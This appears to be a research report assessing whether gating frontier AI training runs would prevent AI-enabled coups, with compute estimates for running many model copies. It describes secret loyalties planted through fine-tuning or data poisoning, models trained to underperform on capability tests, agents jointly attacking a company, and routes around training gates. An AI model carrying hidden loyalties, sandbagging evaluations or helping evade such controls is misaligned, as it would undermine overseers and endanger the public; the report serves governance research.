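# Whether gating frontier training runs misses the uses of AI that matter most for seizing power

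## How a gate on frontier training runs works

A training gate is a proposed control on AI chips. Anyone who wanted to use these chips for a very large training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, would first need permission from several independent parties. All other uses would need no permission. Some governments already impose reporting requirements on large training runs, but no government or company operates a training gate.

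One argument for a gate concerns power grabs, in which a person or small group, including a leader already in office, illegitimately seizes control of a state. People who attempt this have usually depended on soldiers, officials and technicians who could refuse to help, but sufficiently capable AI systems might do much of their work instead. A group that trained such a system in secret would have a capability nobody else had.

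### Training, inference and the chips that do both

Current AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to an input. Training sets the weights. Chips run a batch of data through the model, compare its output with the desired output, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, and update the weights. They repeat this cycle with new batches, for weeks or months for the largest models. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer, which uses only the first step of the cycle and leaves the weights unchanged. A model is in deployment when a company runs it continuously, for customers or for its own staff. Many copies can then run at once from the same set of weights, each working on its own task.

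Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, typically on a smaller body of data, to change its behaviour or make it better at a particular task. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that it usually takes around 1 per cent of the computation used in the original run.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Training runs use so many that people write the totals as powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states that sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 16,000 H100s for ten weeks.

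Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do either. In a big training run, thousands of chips adjust the same weights and must constantly exchange results over fast links, whereas a single copy of a finished model needs only a few chips. A data centre can finish a training run and start serving the model within days, without rewiring. A gate on training therefore has to depend on the job the chips are doing rather than on fixed properties of the chips or the building.

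### Where the idea of several keyholders came from

The idea of several parties jointly controlling an AI computation predates the current AI boom. The 2020 research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* has a section on "shareable execution control". Its simplest example is a program that will not start until several users have entered their passwords.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to AI chips. They describe a "start switch" for very large jobs, which several parties would control jointly through digital votes and vetoes. Under a multisignature protocol, each keyholder would have a private cryptographic key, and the chips would begin work only when a request carried every required signature. The keys might go to government regulators, independent auditors or an international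 body. Sastry and colleagues compare this to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorized person to open.

In the proposal Sastry and colleagues describe, keyholders would vote on "the most risky training runs and inference jobs", so it covers more than training. They call the proposal speculative and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it. One of their worries is that a veto, while making it harder for a lone developer to act, gives every keyholder great influence over technical progress. Keyholders would also have to learn enough about a run to judge it, which puts trade secrets at risk. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into cryptographic proofs that could establish facts about a planned run without disclosing the rest.

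Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware controls for readiness and placed multi-party control of training runs in the lowest class. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who should choose the signatories or what should happen when one of them fails to respond.

### The steps of a gate

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the parts could fit together. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company plans a run three times that size.

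A gate on training runs first needs a way to count the operations each run uses. In the design of Petrie and colleagues, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor, and all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through that processor. Whenever the chip produces a partial result, the second processor issues a signed record, or "receipt", of the number of operations behind it. The receipts travel with the results. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z operations to one result, the next receipt shows X + Y + Z. Anyone who traces the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began can find the total for the finished weights. The receipts have to track where each operation went so that none is counted twice. To keep the details private, the final receipt can show only that the total is below some limit.

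The next step after counting operations is to classify the job, because a month of chatbot traffic can use as many operations as a training run. Receipts help because training ends in changed weights and inference ends in outputs such as text. A cloud company without this hardware would have to judge from outside signs such as power draw and network traffic. Classifiers already do this well when customers have no reason to disguise their work.

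If a training run will pass the threshold, the company declares it, the keyholders examine the plan, and those who approve sign a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the rule could require signatures from all of a set of governments or from a majority of them. Without a valid licence, the second processors block any operation that would carry the run past 10^26 FLOP. Licences would expire and need renewal, because a chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block an order to stop.

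Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a way to build the lock into the chip. Thousands of tiny circuits each hold a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with every authorized operation. While the allowance is zero, the circuit shuts off the part of the chip it controls. Several parties could share the signing key, so that stealing one party's share would gain a thief nothing. The lock applies to every kind of operation, so it would halt inference as readily as training. In this design, any decision to gate only training would come from the rules, not the hardware.

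Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" of work that needs no licence, such as jobs on small clusters of chips and inference on particular models that the authorities have signed as safe. Most chips that serve models to users might then never need a licence. A gate that covers only training is more permissive, because it lets any job other than a training run above the threshold go ahead without examination, whichever model the job uses and however many chips it occupies.

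The meter, like the signatures, is still only a proposal. H100s already have counters that track operations, but these were designed for debugging, and Ansari thinks they offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

### Why gate only the largest runs

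The reasons for placing the gate at large training runs are mostly practical. Such runs are rare. The MIRI draft put the number of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025, and Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations at the frontier. Each run uses thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks, which makes it hard to hide. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

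Timing matters as much, because keyholders can decide whether to allow a run before the weights exist. A developer spending that much calculates the required computation beforehand, from the model's design and the quantity of data, and keyholders can use the same figure. After training, the weights are a file that people can copy, publish or steal, and Sastry and colleagues rest much of their case for regulating development on this point. A single copy needs so few chips that no regulator could find every place where a stolen model is running, and some harms, such as the design of a new pathogen, need very little use of the model.

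Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to game. A developer who shrinks a training run to stay below it, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. Better algorithms lower the computation needed for a given level of ability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress in the field rather than evasion.

Privacy is another reason to prefer the narrow rule. A cloud company can count the operations in a customer's training run without seeing the data or the design of the model. Monitoring inference intrudes more on privacy, because the inputs are people's questions and documents.

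These arguments support a threshold better than they support a gate. Training computation predicts how well a model does on its training task, which predicts its abilities, which predict its risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these relationships is imprecise. They recommend using the threshold as an "initial filter" that triggers notification and testing, and would base most restrictions on the test results. Keyholders who vote before a run begins have no finished model to test. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require tests at intervals during training and halt the run if the model exceeded a set level of ability. They admit that a developer might train the model to underperform on the tests, and that nobody has a reliable solution.

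### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The laws that use training thresholds use them to decide which models or training runs face extra requirements, and none requires developers to get approval before training. Under the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A United States executive order of October 2023 required reports on runs above 10^26 operations until it was revoked in January 2025.

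Two American states have since adopted the 10^26 figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers above that threshold to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, with heavier duties for the largest companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

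None of these laws imposes duties based on how much inference someone runs. In *Beyond Training*, a survey from September, Ansari (2026) reached that conclusion about the EU Act, the revoked American order and the UK's non-statutory approach, and the two state laws likewise define a frontier model by training computation. The laws do cover inference in limited ways. Heim and Koessler point out that a recital of the EU Act counts the inference used to generate synthetic training data towards the training total. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, however much they use them.

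Proposals for international agreements generally set lower limits and stricter consequences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time of drafting. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require declaration, approval and oversight, according to the summary in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). This is the closest any of these texts comes to a training gate. A separate limit covers further training of existing models. All three limits apply to training, and according to the draft, it would not be feasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public. No government backs the agreement, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues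 (2026), who published it in conference proceedings in July, write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Other drafts propose a wide range of limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 could reach the lowest of these in less than two weeks, but would need about 160,000 weeks to reach the 10^26 FLOP in the state laws.

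A person or small group with access to a powerful model could run many copies of it, spend more computation on each task, fine-tune it cheaply, or download another model's published weights. None of these requires starting a training run above the gate's threshold, so the gate might not stop that person or group from seizing power.

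## Which routes to seizing power need a new training run

Whether that gap matters depends on how someone would use AI to seize power and which steps would require training a new model. The most detailed account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. The report considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. No such system existed when it was written in April 2025, but the report notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought one plausible within five or ten years.

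### How AI could change a coup

In a military coup, officers use their troops to take over the government. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power until nobody can oppose them. Davidson gave Venezuela as the best example of this in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. But plotters do not need the support of most of the army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and so side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters who capture a radio station, announce their victory and meet no open opposition can succeed even if most of the army would have preferred the old government. Davidson thinks a coup could also succeed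 with an automated army if 10 per cent of its systems obeyed the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three ways in which advanced AI would make coups easier. One is singular loyalty, in which AI systems that obey only one leader replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse that leader's orders. A president might arrange this openly by arguing that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief.

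Another route is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone else. The head of an AI company who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI systems could order those systems to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, until it reached the systems the army uses.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have AI capabilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design that nobody else can match. Executives or senior officials within the few organisations that develop frontier models could keep the strongest ones for themselves, citing security. Davidson and his co-authors point out that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI speeds up AI research, a few months could give them an enormous lead.

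### The computation that each path needs

These risk factors open five paths to power. Four use military AI, and the fifth covers conventional coups and "backsliding", in which a leader dismantles checks and balances from within the political system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar sort the paths by risk factor, but the steps they describe also give a fair idea of the kind of computation involved.

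In the first path, a flawed command structure, the army buys autonomous robots whose software puts one person's orders above the law. Someone has to train that software, but Davidson told AXRP that he expects specialised systems, rather than one general-purpose model, to control particular weapons. A specialised system probably needs much less computation than a frontier run. Developers could decide whom the robots obey through instructions or fine-tuning, which takes even less computation. After the army deploys the robots, the coup itself takes only the inference that operates them.

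Secret loyalties in military systems involve more training than any other path. Davidson thinks the staff who fine-tune a finished model would be well placed to insert the loyalty, perhaps in an extra stage that they don't report. Later models that inherit the loyalty could well need frontier runs, each of which keyholders would have to approve. But a run's size and declared purpose wouldn't reveal a hidden loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defences against such loyalties, lists data poisoning as a means of attack in both the original training and later fine-tuning, so keyholders who inspected only the plan for the original run could miss the attack.

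To seize power by hacking, plotters would break into the army's autonomous systems, disable some and take over the rest. They would need a model far better at hacking than anything the defenders had, and enough inference compute to find flaws in many systems at once. If one company's AI had designed most of those systems, they might share the same flaws, which would be quicker to find. The plotters would not need to train anything at this stage.

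Only one of the four military paths, a secret build-out of military force, does not require the army to have deployed AI already. The plotters would use AI to design weapons and run automated factories, avoiding the large human workforce that would normally give such a project away. Davidson and colleagues expect that a single AI company's systems could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Nearly all of the computing for that research would be inference, although someone would also have to train the software that controls the weapons.

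In conventional coups and backsliding, AI does political work such as planning strategy, writing propaganda, watching opponents and finding legal loopholes. Leaders could also replace officials with AI systems and then enforce the law selectively against their rivals. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar argues that power could become concentrated without any coup. Checks and balances evolved to work at human speed, and she doubts they would restrain a vast AI workforce. All of this can be done by running existing models, with some fine-tuning if the leader wants more obedient AI officials.

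| Path | What must exist beforehand | Computation used along the path | Would a training gate apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Armies that rely on autonomous systems | Training or fine-tuning of control software, then inference to operate it | Probably not, because the software is likely to fall below the threshold |
| Secret loyalties in military systems | A company whose models help to build military systems | Fine-tuning to insert the loyalty, inference to conceal and spread it, frontier runs for later generations | Yes, at each new frontier run, but approval would not reveal the loyalty |
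| Hacking of military systems | Armies that rely on autonomous systems, and a model with superior hacking ability | Mass inference | No |
| Secret build-out of force | A model with superior ability in military research, and automated factories | Mass inference, with some training of control software | Only if the control software needs a very large run |
| Conventional coups and backsliding | A model better at strategy than the opponents' models, or AI systems in government offices | Mass inference, perhaps with fine-tuning | No |

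### The case that a frontier run must come first

All five paths also require somebody to train the capable general-purpose model that does the planning, hacking or design work, a step the table leaves out. That training run would exceed the threshold. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, and that all three risk factors depended on far more advanced systems. If this is still true when a gate comes into force, nobody can complete any of the paths until the keyholders have approved at least one more frontier run. The keyholders could refuse or postpone runs until governments and developers had protections in place, without having to recognise a plot.

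Exclusive access is another reason to gate training runs, because its value depends on how far the plotters' model is ahead of everyone else's. Rival developers catch up, opponents buy comparable models, and defenders use those models to repair their systems, so a group that stopped training would gradually lose its advantage. To keep it, the group would have to keep training stronger models, and under a gate the keyholders would learn of every such run. This matters because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that a small group could conceal how capable its models had become. When they wrote, companies did not have to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

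They also suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to have the means. Keyholders who prevented a secret lead would remove the temptation for such people, even if a determined plotter could get around the gate. They suggest something similar to a gate themselves, in which AI research projects that use a lot of computation, not only training runs, could require sign-off from more people.

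### What existing models can already do

This case weakens if models that already exist can do the plotters' work. Most of the evidence concerns hacking and persuasion.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated the American company Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company.

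AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The simulated company had stronger defences than the one in the April test, and AISI had not planted a weakness for the models to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the company's research systems, and they did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

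Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would pay for more than 400,000 such attacks.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions of the models. The company had automatic protection software, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. Its network was small, had no cloud services and lacked a standard Windows protection. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into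 any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. However, AISI suspects that the models can do more than its test showed.

A coup by hacking would be much harder than Zero Energy. The plotters would have to control many military systems at once while defenders fought back, and the army would already have to depend on autonomous machines. Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that military systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for this to work. Better hacking does not change that, because it depends on the army's own decision to automate.

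The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026). It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, in which AI systems competed with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI systems raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm.

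Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the AI systems were more persuasive because they produced more information more quickly. Coached experts could match them when the AI had to write at human speed and in messages of human length. This suggests that a political campaign could gain a good deal just by running an existing model. But the experiments took place in text conversations and measured people's opinions and donations. They come nowhere near testing the scenario Davidson and colleagues imagine, in which a leader uses superior AI to win landslide elections and then dissolves the legislature. Much of the advantage might also cancel out if both sides in an election used the same models.

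Neither set of tests covers strategic planning, weapons design or the control of robots. The conventional paths need strategic planning most, and Davidson told AXRP that he expects AI to master it later than programming or mathematics, because developers can check a program or a proof automatically, while a political strategy plays out in a complicated society over a long time. On this evidence, existing models fall well short of what a coup would require, so it is plausible that at least one more frontier run must come first.

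The shortfall may not last long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that two newer models had already beaten that trend. Zero Energy also gives some support for gating. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at the test that the newer models always passed, so the ability arrived with a new model. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from a larger training run and how much from cheaper training afterwards that a gate might miss.

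### Runs with a legitimate purpose

If a gate were in force before anyone trained a model that could help with a coup, the model's developer would still apply for permission and give an ordinary reason, such as a better product or stronger national defence. Most of the stories Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use to illustrate their paths begin this way. In one, a company automates its own research, becomes an industrial giant, and orders its robots to manufacture an army of drones only when the government tries to break it up. In another, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds, and the president later uses the AI's hacking abilities against the country's own military. Keyholders would have had no obvious reason to refuse either project, and the future plotters may not even have been planning a coup when training began.

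Once training ends, the keyholders have no further power over the model. People can use the same weights to write software and later to plan a takeover, without a new training run. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI system's abilities can also keep growing after its underlying model is finished, through more computation spent on each task, better software around the model, and access to restricted assets. Keyholders who approved a run based on what the finished model was likely to do would therefore have judged a weaker system than the one the plotters eventually used.

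The argument about exclusive access is also weaker than it looks, because the leading company can protect its position without a new training run. Davidson and colleagues mention that it could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, adds that a country or company with a temporary lead could make its dominance permanent by securing scarce minerals or sites for power generation before others understood their importance. A gate might even help the leading company stay ahead with the model it already had, if the keyholders approved its run and then refused the next applicants.

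Some paths don't require a lead in AI. Davidson thinks that a president whose military robots were openly loyal could succeed without a superior AI adviser, because the strategy would be obvious. The president's advantage would come from controlling which software the robots run, since opponents with equally good models could not install their own.

These objections leave the keyholders with one real decision about each frontier model: before it exists, they can decide whether anyone should have such a system and who else should know about it. That decision could delay all five paths, but it would be a poor way to tell a dangerous developer from a harmless one, since both would submit much the same application.

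### Who would have to ask permission

A gate would most completely stop outsiders, such as a terrorist group or a political movement with no connection to an AI company. They have no frontier weights and few chips, so they could not train a frontier model without the keyholders' consent. But few of them could afford such a run anyway, and they would find it easier to steal a model or download one with open weights. They also have little access to the armies and ministries that most of the routes depend on.

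Foreign states are outsiders with far greater resources. They may have their own data centres, and a gate would not bind them unless they had agreed to it or their chips contained the lock. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack would appeal to a country's enemies because it can let the attacker control the weapons as well as disable them.

A military faction would probably use models that its government already had. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a scenario in which a handful of officers have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools. They break into the AI adviser that the rest of the army relies on and make it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. This would take a modest amount of inference and no training, so the officers would not need to influence the keyholders or ask them for anything.

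A head of state normally controls neither the weights nor the chips, and Davidson told AXRP that the government would have to intervene heavily in a company's work to get exclusive access. But a president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason at each step. Some keyholders would probably be officials the president could replace. Requiring signatures from several governments, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, would reduce that danger, but only for new training runs. A president could demand unrestricted use of an existing model without a signature. Davidson considers executive coups especially likely in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by any route, at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up".

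The head of a leading AI company would have to deal with the keyholders most often, because the company must apply again for every frontier model. This person would find it harder than a president to replace them. A better test might expose a secret loyalty years after it was planted. The army would check what it bought, and the loyalty would have to survive in hundreds of different weapons systems. The executive would also have to be confident that the AI was loyal and not using the coup to pursue its own goals.

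Yet the same executive has exclusive access to the company's models by default, without having to steal one or pressure anyone. *AI Integrity* warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation when AI abilities suddenly jump. Between approvals for training runs, the company can run its existing models on every chip it controls.

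## Running many copies of a model that already exists

When a training run ends, the company can use the same chips to run copies of the new model, and a gate on training would not require it to get permission. How much this would help someone seize power depends on how many copies the chips can run and how much the copies can achieve together.

### Why one training run leaves room for so many copies

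Training takes a great deal of computation because a model has to process trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to a note in Forethought's coup report, Alibaba says it trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would need more than 11,000 years to write that many. Chips that can process that much text in a few months can run a very large number of copies at once.

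A simple division gives the number of copies:

copies = chip throughput ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy)

Chip throughput is the total number of FLOP all the chips perform each second. The part in brackets is the number of FLOP one copy uses each second.

Suppose a training run uses 10^26 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Its chips perform about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second on average. If the finished model needs 4 × 10^11 FLOP to write a token, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, a copy uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second. The same chips could run about 580,000 copies at once.

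Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) gives a way to check these assumptions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight the model uses on a token. It then adds the operations needed for attention, the step that brings in information from earlier text. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights on each token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token, so each token takes 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP before attention.

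The worked example assumes about six times as much, which would suit a model that uses 200 billion weights on each token. Developers of the strongest closed models don't publish this number. Epoch AI guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, so a figure several times higher is reasonable. The assumed speed is better supported. In Epoch AI's spot checks, Kimi K2.6 and three leading closed models delivered 30 to 60 tokens a second to each user.

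The weakest assumption is that the chips work as efficiently in inference as they did in training. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step the chips have to load the weights from memory again, so they often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated computing speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. If the chips in the example managed only 30 per cent of their training throughput, they could run about 170,000 copies.

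### Ten thousand copies for a year

Few plans would need all of those copies. Ten thousand of them, writing continuously for a year, would use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a sixteenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so running the ten thousand copies would take 200 H100s at full speed, or about 700 at 30 per cent utilisation.

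The 700 chips needed to run the 10,000 copies are a tiny share of a leading company's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's data centres at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would give the same performance), and 700 is 0.04 per cent of that.

The comparison with legal thresholds shows only how small the job is. These laws don't count this kind of inference, so running the copies for longer would never reach a threshold. To cover the example, a rule would have to count inference and set a much lower limit than the state laws do.

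The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time by a factor of ten. Computation per token and writing speed have the same effect because the formula multiplies them.

| Assumption changed | Copies the training chips could run | FLOP used by 10,000 copies in a year | H100s for 10,000 copies, at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580,000 | 6 × 10^24 | 700 |
| Ten times the FLOP per token, or ten times the speed | 58,000 | 6 × 10^25 | 7,000 |
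| A tenth of the FLOP per token, or a tenth of the speed | 5.8 million | 6 × 10^23 | 70 |
| Ten times the chip throughput | 5.8 million | 6 × 10^24 | 700 |
| A tenth of the chip throughput | 58,000 | 6 × 10^24 | 700 |

Even the most compute-intensive case needs only 7,000 H100s, less than half the number it would take to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in ten weeks.

These totals leave out the text that the copies read. Agents, which are copies that work through long tasks using software tools, read far more than they write. Epoch AI takes 25,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written as typical of agents that write computer programs. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so if the chips processed all of that text from scratch, 10,000 agents would use 26 times the computation in the example, or 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

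In practice the chips store intermediate results from text that a copy has already read, which saves most of this work. In one of its cost calculations, Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the tokens read have been stored this way. On that assumption the 10,000 agents would use about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and need roughly 4,000 H100s. Agents also spend time waiting for programs to finish or people to answer, which lowers the total further. The figure of 6 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore reasonable for copies that mostly write, but it could be several times too low for agents that read a lot.

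Epoch AI's estimates, based on benchmarks of real equipment, lead to a similar range. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 could write 400,000 tokens a second, with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write in each request. Ten thousand copies would then need about 90 chips. With 128,000 tokens to read in each request, they would need about 3,500. The larger figure is probably too high for agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange and so ignores the computation that agents can reuse from earlier turns. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million chips of this generation by the end of 2025, so 3,500 would be about one in a thousand of them.

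### Published estimates of the number of copies

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. Ord considers this number important for governance because it affects how much a new model can change the world on the day it is ready. The number falls if each copy needs more computation for its task, and Ord calculates that a hundredfold increase would cut it to 1 per cent.

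Amodei's estimate is several times higher than the 580,000 in the worked example, but the gap is easy to close. As the table shows, a model that needs a tenth of the computation per token, or a cluster ten times as powerful, would give 5.8 million. Amodei also assumes that the copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A company could run more copies by running them more slowly.

The Forethought report looks further ahead and estimates much larger numbers. By 2030, it says, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that matched human experts. A diagram in the online version says 1 to 10 billion, but the report's notes give a wider range, equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion human workers. Since each copy works about five times as many hours as a person, that is 1 million to 10 billion copies.

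This range is wide because we don't know how much computation the human brain uses. The calculation assumes that AI systems will think at human speed and use computation as efficiently as the brain does. Forethought estimates that the brain uses between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. The copies in the worked example use 2 × 10^13, near the bottom of that estimate. Ten billion copies would be possible only if the brain, and any AI that matched it, needed no more than 10^13.

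Both ends of the range imply that one company has about 10^23 FLOP per second, equal to 100 million H100s. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the whole world would have that many H100-equivalents by December 2027. OpenAI would need about sixty times its 1.7 million. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If OpenAI's stock grew as fast, it would reach 100 million in about four and a half years. The assumption about chips is optimistic but possible, while the one about efficiency is much harder to check.

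Forethought points out that an AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, whereas an average American worker works about 1,800. Ten thousand copies would therefore work as many hours as nearly 49,000 employees. The 580,000 copies from the worked example would match the hours of 2.8 million employees, equal to about a seventh of the world's full-time researchers and developers, who number 20 million according to Forethought's sources. These figures compare hours worked, and would apply to output only if an hour of the model's work were worth an hour of a person's.

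### Deployments that already exist

Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to company figures reported in Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. At the rates in the worked example, those agents would need about 2,000 H100s, not counting the compute to process what they read. The count covers only that platform and excludes customers, so the company's chips are probably running far more copies.

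The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one every 80 seconds for each agent. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that a second system later reviewed the agents' work and referred only about 50 cases a week to people. Anthropic also said that its model, Claude, was not fully autonomous in any area of research and development that the company measured.

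The figures come from the company, but it had little reason to exaggerate the number of agents in a report meant to reassure the public about oversight. The figures matter for a training gate because running these agents is ordinary work. An executive who wanted 10,000 copies for another purpose could reassign a third of the existing fleet, and the chips would do much the same kind of computation as before.

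Groups of agents far smaller than any of the estimates above can already do serious damage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had acted together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was not an attempt to seize power, and breaking into one company falls far short of controlling an army.

### Whether more copies mean more power

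How much extra copies help depends on whether a job can be split into independent parts. Persuasion is easy to split: if an average conversation lasted ten minutes, 10,000 copies could hold 1.4 million conversations a day, and doubling the copies would double the number. Looking for flaws in thousands of separate computer systems, reading the messages of a large population, and processing applications in a government office are also easy to split. A leader who used AI for surveillance and selective law enforcement would benefit steadily from more copies until the model had reached everyone.

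How people respond can still limit what many copies of a model achieve. Voters have to be willing to talk to the AI, and if the copies contacted every voter five times, the fifth attempt would probably win fewer new supporters than the first.

Other jobs have stages that must happen in order. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how quickly these stages come to dominate:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

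Here p is the share of the work that can be divided and N is the number of copies. If p is 95 per cent, 100 copies finish a project about 17 times as fast as one copy, and 10,000 copies finish it just under 20 times as fast. No number of copies can make it more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5 per cent of the work takes as long as it would with one copy.

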